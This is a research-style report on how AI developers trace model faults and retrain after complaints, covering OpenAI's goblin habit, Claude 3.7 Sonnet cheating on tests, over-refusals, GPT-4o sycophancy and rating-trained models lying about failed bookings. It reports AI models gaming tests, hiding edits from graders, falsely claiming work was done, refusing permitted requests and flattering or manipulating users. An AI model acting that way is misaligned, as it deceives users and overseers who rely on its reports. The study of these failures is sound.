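Customers can also mistake a hidden restriction for a fault. In June 2026 Anthropic limited how much its model Claude Fable 5 would help with AI development, including work on infrastructure for training large models. According to Fortune (2026), the model still answered such requests, but less effectively and without telling the user about the limits. Its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, visibly redirected the user to a less powerful model. Anthropic disclosed the hidden limits in the system card and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

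That is a small share, but in the earlier example of 10 million runs a month it would be 3,000 runs, 30 times as many as those with the false claim of a completed action. An AI research company that ran into the restriction could spend days looking for a bug in its own prompt. Even if it sent Anthropic a perfect report, Anthropic would have nothing to repair.

The question came up again in November. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a post on X in which Pietro Schirano, a former contract engineer at Anthropic, accused Claude models of sabotaging machine learning research. Schirano had built a tool that passed such work to two other models, Astra and Neon. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not weaken Fable 5.2's answers about AI research when it serves the model, but had limited some of its research skills in training.

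In that case the behaviour did come from the model, and Anthropic had intended at least part of it. Customers could not reliably tell an intended limit from excessive caution or a fault. A developer could make attribution easier by having the model state when a restriction applies, but this would also show people trying to evade the restriction when they had triggered it.

### Why misalignment would be harder to trace

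The faults in both post-mortems reduced the quality of Claude's work. Neither post-mortem shows a model pursuing a goal that Anthropic did not intend, but such a model can produce much the same symptoms. AMD's complaint included Claude ignoring instructions, doing the opposite of what someone had asked, and claiming to have finished work it had not finished. The last of these is essentially the same as the shop's false refund message. A developer that treated such reports as evidence of dishonesty might retrain the model to be more honest when it needed to repair the software that was deleting the model's reasoning.

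A developer that finds a bug in its harness may also make the opposite mistake and attribute every complaint from that period to the bug. If some of the false claims came from a habit the model learned from its reward signal, those would continue after the bug was fixed. The developer would have to measure false claims separately to find out.

Each of Anthropic's product faults began on a particular day, so the company could look for the cause among recent changes, undo the change and see whether the problem went away. A habit learned in training is usually there from the day the model is released. A business won't find it by comparing the model's behaviour in January and March unless it switched models in between, and the developer can't remove it by restoring an old setting. Tracing and correcting misalignment would therefore probably take longer than the seven weeks between the first change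 and the April post-mortem.

Both accounts also rest on what Anthropic chose to publish. Some commenters suspected that it deleted old reasoning to save money, which outsiders can't check. InfoQ reports another complaint that the April post-mortem doesn't address: Claude Code sometimes hands tasks to the cheaper Haiku model, which a customer can see only in detailed logs. Anthropic denies that it intentionally degrades its models, but this depends on what counts as degrading them, since it knew that medium effort was slightly less intelligent when it made that the default.

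Post-mortems also only cover investigations that found something. If Anthropic closed a bank's report as "could not reproduce" and the bank solved the problem by rewriting its prompt, neither company would have a reason to publish anything. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many reports ended that way, or how many described faults that still exist.

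## Case reports: complaints that changed training

Developers sometimes change how they train a model after people complain, and a few published accounts show how this happens. None clearly begins with a complaint from a business that had built a product on the model. The complaints came from individual users and the developer's own staff, or the developer found the fault before any customer could complain.

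| Fault | Who noticed first | Time to find the cause | What the developer changed | Did the fault go away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins | Users and OpenAI's staff | Four to five months | A reward signal and some training data | Not in the next model, which was already in training |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code only to pass tests | Anthropic's automated monitoring | Known before release | Training tasks, instructions and rewards | It became much less common |
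| GPT-5.2 Instant refused harmless requests | Users | Not published | Not published | OpenAI reports a significant reduction but gives no figure |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped work early | Unclear | Not published | Not published | Yes, or nearly, in Claude Opus 4.5 |

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal habits. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

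The users' complaint started the search, though it was not about goblins. The team looked for goblins because an employee had a hunch. The numbers did not look especially alarming, and the habit had not lowered any test score, so the cause remained unknown for several more months.

Users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let people choose a personality for the model, and one option, Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

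The system prompt explained some of this, but the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same task many times, so OpenAI could use its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained a creature word such as "goblin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets checked, compared with about half if those words had made no difference to the score.

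This did not explain the third of all goblins that appeared outside Nerdy. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training the mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. The reward made playful answers more common, and some of these contained goblins. OpenAI then reused answers written by the model as examples for fine-tuning, which made the model more likely to write goblins in any setting. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

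The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the reward. OpenAI found the words in the data, but it does not describe training the same model without the reused answers.

A business could hardly have worked out that the cause was a reward for a ChatGPT feature. If a law firm that had never used the feature found that its drafting tool had mentioned a goblin in a letter to a client, it would probably have blamed its own prompt.

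### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed immediately when they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt, the same quick fix the clothes shop used for its false refund messages. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins and a list of other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

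That instruction protected only people who used Codex. A business that ran GPT-5.5 in its own harness would have had to write its own. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone could check whether the model still had the habit.

OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after the repairs. Removing the reward should address the cause. Filtering out particular words only targets those words, and rewarding mentions of goblins may also have encouraged other whimsical habits that nobody has thought to count.

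Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to investigate, because a word search finds them. A word search can't pick out false refund messages, because "I've issued your refund" is usually true. A developer could still use OpenAI's method if its training included tasks in which a refund tool rejects the request. It would separate the replies that claimed the refund had gone through from those that said it had failed, and check which kind each reward scored higher. If the training included no such tasks, the developer would have no replies to compare, but it could use the shop's report to design some tasks.

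### Waiting for the next model

The goblin case shows that a developer can understand a fault and still release another model that has it. How long a fix takes to reach customers depends on how often the developer releases models and how long before release it stops changing them. Suppose it releases a model every three months and cannot change it in the last two months before release. A fix found just before that cut-off reaches customers in two months and one found just after it takes five, so the average is three and a half months.

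If finding the cause takes four months, roughly as long as it took with the goblins, the average time from first report to repaired model is seven and a half months. A fault that the clothes shop reported at the start of January would be repaired in mid-August. By then, twelve false refund messages a month at €50 each would have cost the shop €4,500, so it would do much better to change its prompt in January than to wait. The shop would also have to switch to the new model to get the repair.

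These intervals are invented, but three months between releases is realistic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. Frequent releases bring fixes sooner, but they also give businesses more new versions to test.

A developer can sometimes act faster by returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in 2025 within days of releasing an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. This works only if the earlier version does not have the fault.

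### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of passing tests by cheating

Programmers test code by running it on an input and checking the output. If the test input is a curve and the correct output is the area under it, 0.333, a program can pass by calculating the area or by detecting that particular input and returning 0.333. A program that does the second is useless for any other curve.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes wrote programs that returned the values the tests expected without solving the general problem. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, it usually did this after several failed attempts at a proper solution, and occasionally it changed the tests instead. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

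User testing missed the habit because it was rare in normal use. Automated classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) found it in training transcripts, and Anthropic partly fixed it before the release. Anthropic knew about the habit before its customers did and told them about it. The system card advised deployers to ask for general solutions in their system prompts and to watch for unexpected changes to test files. Deployers who read it would not have had to find the cause themselves.

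Anthropic made larger changes when it trained Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025. The *System Card* (2025) explains that Anthropic made its training tasks harder to cheat on and the reward harder to exploit. It also made the instructions in those tasks match what the reward measured. Otherwise, a model can be told to write a general solution but rewarded for anything that passes the tests. Specially trained reviewers looked for cheating, and Anthropic ran new checks throughout training to catch any increase early.

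The table gives the rate of cheating in each test, using the figures that Anthropic corrected in 2025.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that tempt a model to cheat, judged by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| The same tasks, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 80% | 19% | 7% |
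| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The impossible tasks contained a hidden obstacle, such as a faulty test, so the only honest response was to report the problem. Anthropic first published cheating rates of 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4 when the models were instructed not to cheat. The corrected rates are 19% for Opus 4 and 7% for Sonnet 4, so Sonnet 4 cheated less. The card's caption still gives the old conclusion that Opus 4 did best with the instruction and may be the easier of the two to steer.

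The card also reports that cheating fell by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. A simple average of the corrected rates gives falls of about 61% and 69%, so the figure for Opus 4 may date from before the correction.

The size of the improvement also depends on how it is measured. On the tempting tasks, Sonnet 4's rate fell by 91% according to the classifier but by only 48% according to the hidden tests. Anthropic had used classifiers to watch for cheating during training, so the new models may have kept some shortcuts that the classifiers didn't detect. Hidden tests can also fail code that contains honest mistakes, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

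Telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet not to cheat made no useful difference on the impossible tasks. In one transcript, Anthropic asked it to report any incorrect test, but it wrote a special case for the faulty test and said that all the tests had passed. Given the same request, Opus 4 reported that the test was wrong. In the hardest cases, businesses could not rely on the better prompts that the earlier card had recommended and had to wait for the next model.

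### What customers added to the Claude case

TBPN Digest (2025) mentions that users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the habit early on, in its summary of an interview with Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. This second-hand source is weak evidence that anyone's report reached Anthropic, let alone changed the training.

Neither system card credits a customer. The first describes the habit as occasional, while the second calls it "particularly pronounced" compared with an earlier model and introduces tests that imitate real requests to Claude Code. Complaints might explain the change in emphasis, but so might Anthropic's new tests. The company had already said at the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it was working on the problem, so it would probably have made most of the changes without complaints.

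The fault has not entirely gone away. Anthropic (2026) reports that in some recent training exercises, Claude tried to get a passing grade by concealing some of its edits from the grading program. Anthropic gave its models records of these sessions and, without mentioning the hidden edits, asked them to summarise the work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed the edits 96.2% of the time. Anthropic also reports progress on the clothes shop's problem. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Sonnet 5.5 was less likely than Sonnet 5 to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't, though Anthropic doesn't link this to any customer's report.

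### Refusals: what developers changed

Wrongful refusals are easy to notice, so businesses probably report them more readily than any other fault. Developers have also published more about reducing them than about most other faults.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote requests that ranged from harmless to dangerous and generated several answers to each. Classifiers scored the answers for refusal, helpfulness and breaches of policy. Anthropic then paired the answers and trained the model to prefer the better one in each pair. This was the more helpful answer, which counted against unnecessary refusals, unless either answer broke the policy, in which case it was the one that broke it less.

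On Anthropic's internal tests, unnecessary refusals fell by 45% compared with the previous model, or by 31% when the model reasoned at length before answering. One example was a question about which buildings in the video game Minecraft would cause the most casualties if destroyed. Anthropic counted a refusal as unnecessary if a second model had produced a helpful answer to the same request without breaking the policy. This test is sensible, but if the second model was also too cautious, the refusal counted as appropriate.

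Anthropic does not say who complained about the earlier refusals. It did not train the Claude 3 models on anything that users or business customers submitted, so a customer's complaint could affect their training only indirectly, for example by persuading staff to write new examples.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes a more direct link. The company says it had heard feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could safely answer and sometimes sounded preachy. When asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, the older model began with a long explanation of what it could not do, while the new one asked about the bow, the arrow and the wind. OpenAI describes the reduction in unnecessary refusals as significant but publishes neither a rate nor the training change that produced it.

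To measure factual errors more carefully, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, removed identifying details and ran the new model on them. False statements fell by 22.5% when the model could search the web and by 9.6% when it couldn't. On a separate test about subjects such as medicine and law, they fell by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without. Without web access, the model improved only about half as much on the flagged conversations as on the other test. Those conversations may be harder, as OpenAI suggests, but they may also contain kinds of error that the other test under-represents.

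A collection like this stays useful after the original complaints have been dealt with, because the developer can run every later model on it. The comparison between the older and newer models is fair only if OpenAI also reran the older one on the same conversations, because some of its original mistakes would have happened by chance and even an unchanged model would not repeat them all.

### Refusals by the models of 2026

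Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's latest small model, refuses few legitimate requests in the company's tests. Anthropic gave it 61 sensitive but permitted requests about computer security, such as testing a website for weaknesses, ten times each. It helped with 98.9%, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. It also refused 84.3% of harmful requests, up from 66.6%, so it did not become more permissive in general. It refused only one of 300 legitimate questions about elections.

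Progress has been less even on sensitive political and social questions, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 dodges or answers too cautiously slightly more often than most recent Claude models. All these tests concern sensitive subjects, so they provide little evidence about how often a model refuses a valid request for an €80 refund.

Filters now cause many of the refusals that customers see. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index, mostly science questions, to a weaker model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

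Anthropic had expected to block many legitimate biology questions but released the model anyway, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. A laboratory that complained about these refusals might get no change even with perfect evidence, since the company had already decided to accept such refusals. Anthropic kept the broader biology filters for Claude Opus 5.5 but gave the less capable Sonnet 5.5 narrower ones, so the laboratory might do better to switch to Sonnet.

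After critics objected to Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limits visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The company kept the limits and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. It could respond quickly because a developer can adjust a filter without training a new model.

### Cognition and the model that stopped early

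Cognition is about as well placed to report a fault as any business customer. It has run nearly every generation of Claude inside Devin, and its engineers test each new model on a real day's work and ask whether they would keep the code. It also has reason to take reporting seriously, because its own customers can't tell whose model produced a fault. TBPN Digest explains that Cognition deliberately hides which model Devin is using.

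Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut work short as its context filled. Anthropic described the same behaviour in two engineering articles and added resets to its harness because of it. In Anthropic's tests, summarising the earlier conversation and letting the agent continue was not enough. Each reset had to start a fresh agent with notes on the work so far, which made runs slower and more expensive.

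Anthropic wrote in one article that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, and in the other that the behaviour was "gone". It did not credit Cognition or any other customer in either article, or identify a change in training that might have removed it. Opus 4.5 came out about two months after Sonnet 4.5, so much of its training may have been finished before any customer had used Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic may have fixed the problem deliberately, or the problem may have disappeared as a side effect of some other change.

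Once Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early, the resets in Anthropic's harness became "dead weight". A business that had built similar resets would keep paying for them until it tested the new model without them. Businesses therefore also need to hear when a developer has repaired a fault.

Anthropic published Cognition's other complaints in a customer interview, *Working at the frontier* (2026). Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, says that earlier models investigating a software failure would "confidently claim the first plausible thing they discover and then stop". Cognition's engineers learned to ignore them. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, found the root cause and stated what it did not know. The interview is marketing, and Alberti does not suggest that Cognition's complaints led to the improvement.

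Cognition has also built a benchmark, Frontier Code, because existing ones gave high scores to code that passed the tests but wasn't good enough for a real product. On its hardest part, the previous Opus model scored around 10% and Fable 5 about 30%. A test like this could be more useful to a developer than a complaint, because it defines the fault precisely and can be rerun on every new model, though few businesses could afford to build one.

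### Why so few cases are public

These cases are too few to estimate how often complaints change training, and they are not a representative sample. The public learned about the goblin habit largely because people found a strange instruction in Codex after GPT-5.5 came out and talked about it so much that OpenAI published an explanation. If the habit had been an awkward turn of phrase, OpenAI might have fixed it just as carefully without telling anyone.

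Reports from businesses are even less likely to become public, since neither the business nor the developer gains much by publicising a fault. A customer's report may also be one of several reasons for a change, and by the time a new model is ready, people may have forgotten which report mattered.

Anthropic sometimes credits business customers when their complaint is simple. Early users of the system that became its Managed Agents service objected that they had to connect their private networks to Anthropic's before Claude could work with their data. Anthropic redesigned the system and describes this as solving one of its earliest customer complaints. The change was to the harness, and nobody had to work out whether the model was at fault. A business's report of a false refund message is much harder to address because it does raise that question.

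The lack of cases leaves a business with no good public evidence that reporting a model's behaviour will lead to a change in its training, though it does not show that developers ignore business customers. In the earlier calculation, a report with a 10% chance of producing a fix was worth writing only if the shop had not already changed its prompt. Nobody outside the developers knows whether the real chance is 10% or 0.1%.

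More reports may now affect training without any public record of it. Anthropic's description of Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists feedback and bug reports among the possible sources of its training data, whereas the Claude 3 models were not trained on anything customers had submitted. If the clothes shop sends in its twelve chats, they could be used to train a later model even if nobody finds out why the agent announced those refunds.

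## Experiments and deployments that train on users' feedback

A developer's staff can use feedback from customers to work out what went wrong and change the training, as OpenAI did with the goblins. The developer can also turn the feedback into a reward signal and train the model to earn better ratings, without anyone having to find out why a rating was good or bad.

People can chat with Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model behind the characters sometimes answered in English when a user had written in Hindi. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta collected examples from real conversations, corrected a scoring program that favoured English, and retrained the model. On a difficult test set, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

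Training directly on ratings skips this diagnosis, as well as the triage and attribution steps where many reports get lost. It can also use far more feedback than staff could read. But a rating records how satisfied someone was at the time, and the customer who was falsely told "I've issued your refund" was satisfied when they read it.

### How ratings become a reward signal

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a message and leave a heart. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict whether a message would get a heart, using a million messages chosen so that 10% had one. This predictor, called a reward model, can score answers that no user has seen. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training moved the chatbot towards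 the highest-scoring one.

Other reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators, who are people paid to judge answers, choose the better of two, and training adjusts the scores r until they fit the choices under this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. With a gap of three points, it predicts 95%.

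Developers usually combine several reward signals, and the weights can determine which behaviour training reinforces. Suppose the shop's refund tool has rejected a request. An honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 10% of customers, while a reply falsely announcing a refund gets one from 60%. A second score, for general quality, gives the honest reply 0.7 and the false one 0.5, because it catches some false claims. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.51. If they make up 30%, the false reply scores higher, at 0.53 to 0.52, and training will make false announcements more common.

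These numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. If the quality score isn't based on the refund tool's output, both replies may get the same score, and then any weight on customers' ratings favours the false reply.

### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests is called sycophancy.

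The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not describe training the same update without the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

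OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to go by this trial rather than the testers' impressions.

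The trial was a poor check on this update because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get better ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both the training and the trial.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring, which included users' feedback, had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Using feedback as a reward signal had helped to cause the fault, and people reading users' feedback later helped to expose it.

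OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published that week, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company had previously used tests for deception mostly to track progress, but now promised to block a release over deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

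### What Meta's users rewarded

The GPT-4o episode involved too many changes at once to isolate the effect of ratings. Han and colleagues' experiment is more informative because they trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions. They tested each version on at least a million real prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
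|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

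The 9.7% gain was small in absolute terms. Per million prompts, the version with the most weight on hearts would earn about 280 more hearts but write "bye" in about 20,800 more replies. Most people who received a changed reply never reacted to it. The gain is also less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user may have sent many.

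Han and colleagues conclude that careful weighting can raise users' satisfaction while largely preserving helpfulness and safety. That is fair for the version with the lower weight, but the other version's 16% drop in helpfulness is a large loss. Their reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so it would be unreliable for checking whether a refund had gone through.

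The same reward model was much better at forecasting. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, its scores correlated strongly (0.95) with changes in how many hearts users gave. A developer could use such forecasts as one warning among several before a release, without training on them.

### Lies about failed bookings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings could produce outright deception. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

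One of their four settings is almost the same as the case of the shop's refund. A user asks the model to book a flight, for example, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never called the tool.

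In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot when it encouraged them to give in, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from what it knew about them, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sound advice. A developer that checked a random sample of these conversations would mostly see good answers.

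The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on how it behaved as a therapist, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the booking setting, using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

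These experiments show what this kind of training can do if some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users do so, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. This is a serious limitation for the therapist scenario, but less so for the flight booking scenario, since almost anyone who couldn't see the error would be pleased to hear that their flight was booked. The models were small and are now old, although larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Commercial developers combine ratings with other signals, and the side effects in Meta's live test were much milder.

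### Evidence from real people

Later studies have involved real people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes training a model to write sales text that appealed to a simulated audience, then showing the results to human participants. The participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training on simulated customers can therefore make a model at least slightly better at appealing to real ones. The comparison measured which text made people more likely to buy, but not whether buying was a good decision.

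*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that users gave higher ratings to chats that could distort their beliefs or actions. The study also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, the reward model sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, and overall it did not reliably discourage such answers.

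The users' ratings are the best available evidence that real people can reward behaviour that may harm them. They show only a correlation, among people who chose to leave a rating. The study did not train a model on those ratings. Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may want to defer to an AI model. All the ratings came from individual users of Claude's own app, so they are weak evidence of what a bank or a shop would reward.

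### Cursor's model, retrained every few hours

A deployer that trains its own model can use signals closer to its customers' work. Cursor, whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's database while running on Claude, also has its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, describes how the company retrains Composer on what its users do.

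Cursor deploys a version of its model, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for any decline and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the customer's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margin of error for them.

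The training also produced reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

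Composer therefore learned to ask too many questions, and Meta's chatbot too few. Each behaviour came from a flaw specific to that model's reward, so a fix for one model would not have helped the other.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely when a company trains on real use, but also harder to get away with, because users complain when their work isn't done, so each hack serves as a bug report. This is plausible for faults that users notice. Both hacks they describe also left obvious traces (broken calls and missing edits). A programmer who believes a false claim that all the tests passed will probably keep the code and send no complaint. Cursor typically gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, which may be well before the code fails.

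Cursor partly combined ratings with diagnosis in a later version. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, a single mistake hardly changes the final score, so the model gets little information about what to correct. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools. The hint makes a better choice more likely, and Cursor trains the model to make that choice without the hint. The same method might work for one false sentence in a long refund chat, but someone or something would first have to identify the sentence as false.

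Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor uses what it learns from its users to improve Composer, but nothing in this process sends that information back to Moonshot. Like Keeta, Cursor has become a developer itself, which shortens the path from finding a fault to fixing it.

### Whether later ratings, experts and separate tests can correct the reward

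The most direct remedy is to ask people for a rating after they have found out what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see which televisions had it. They trained one version of the assistant on ratings given straight after the chat, and another on ratings given after a simulated result of the purchase. A language model played the customer in both. The simulated result depends on what the customer bought rather than on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

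They then recruited 200 people, half of whom used each version.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost identical immediate ratings, so a developer that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. But the other assistant left its customers worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

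This is good evidence for the remedy in cases where the outcome soon becomes clear. The participants had one simple requirement and learned within minutes whether the product met it. A refund is nearly as simple. If the shop asked for ratings two weeks later, approval of the false message might fall from 60% to 5%, while approval of the honest reply stayed at 10%. The honest reply would then score higher whatever weight the developer gave to ratings. But a developer that retrains every five hours can't wait two weeks for ratings, and it might delete the chat before some of them arrived.

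Some people never find out that an AI model misled them. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, so a later rating from them would be just as favourable as the first.

Nie and colleagues decided against training Meta's AI characters directly on users' reactions, because users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and often gave one to a friendly goodbye. Reward models trained on these reactions also took shortcuts, such as scoring the topic or mood of earlier messages instead of the latest answer. The team used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward and gave users' reactions a minor role in selecting training examples.

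Even an expert annotator can't tell whether a refund went through if they see only the conversation. Williams and colleagues expect models to learn to exploit annotators too, but they expect this to be harder than exploiting users, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will judge it.

Separate tests are a further safeguard. According to the reward model, the twelfth version of Meta's model beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users. On conversations from internal testers, it won only 43.7% of the time. In a live trial, time or activity per engaged user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the model had learned the quirks of its reward model. It now treats a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of conversations, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

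Such tests catch only the problems they measure. Meta was trying to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much, and seven of the eight versions released to the public did so. The share of replies with a positive tone also rose, from about 45% to 60%, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. A model that flattered its users might well pass the same tests.

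Correcting the reward can also create new faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training a model to be truthful can reward deception that is harder to detect. Preliminary experiments on open-weight models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) suggest that making a model less responsive to its users can make it less reliable. For example, an agent should change its answer if a customer points out that it has looked up the wrong order.

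Cursor can see whether customers keep its agent's edits because they work in its product. The developer of the shop's model would need the shop to share its ledger before it could train on whether the €80 arrived.
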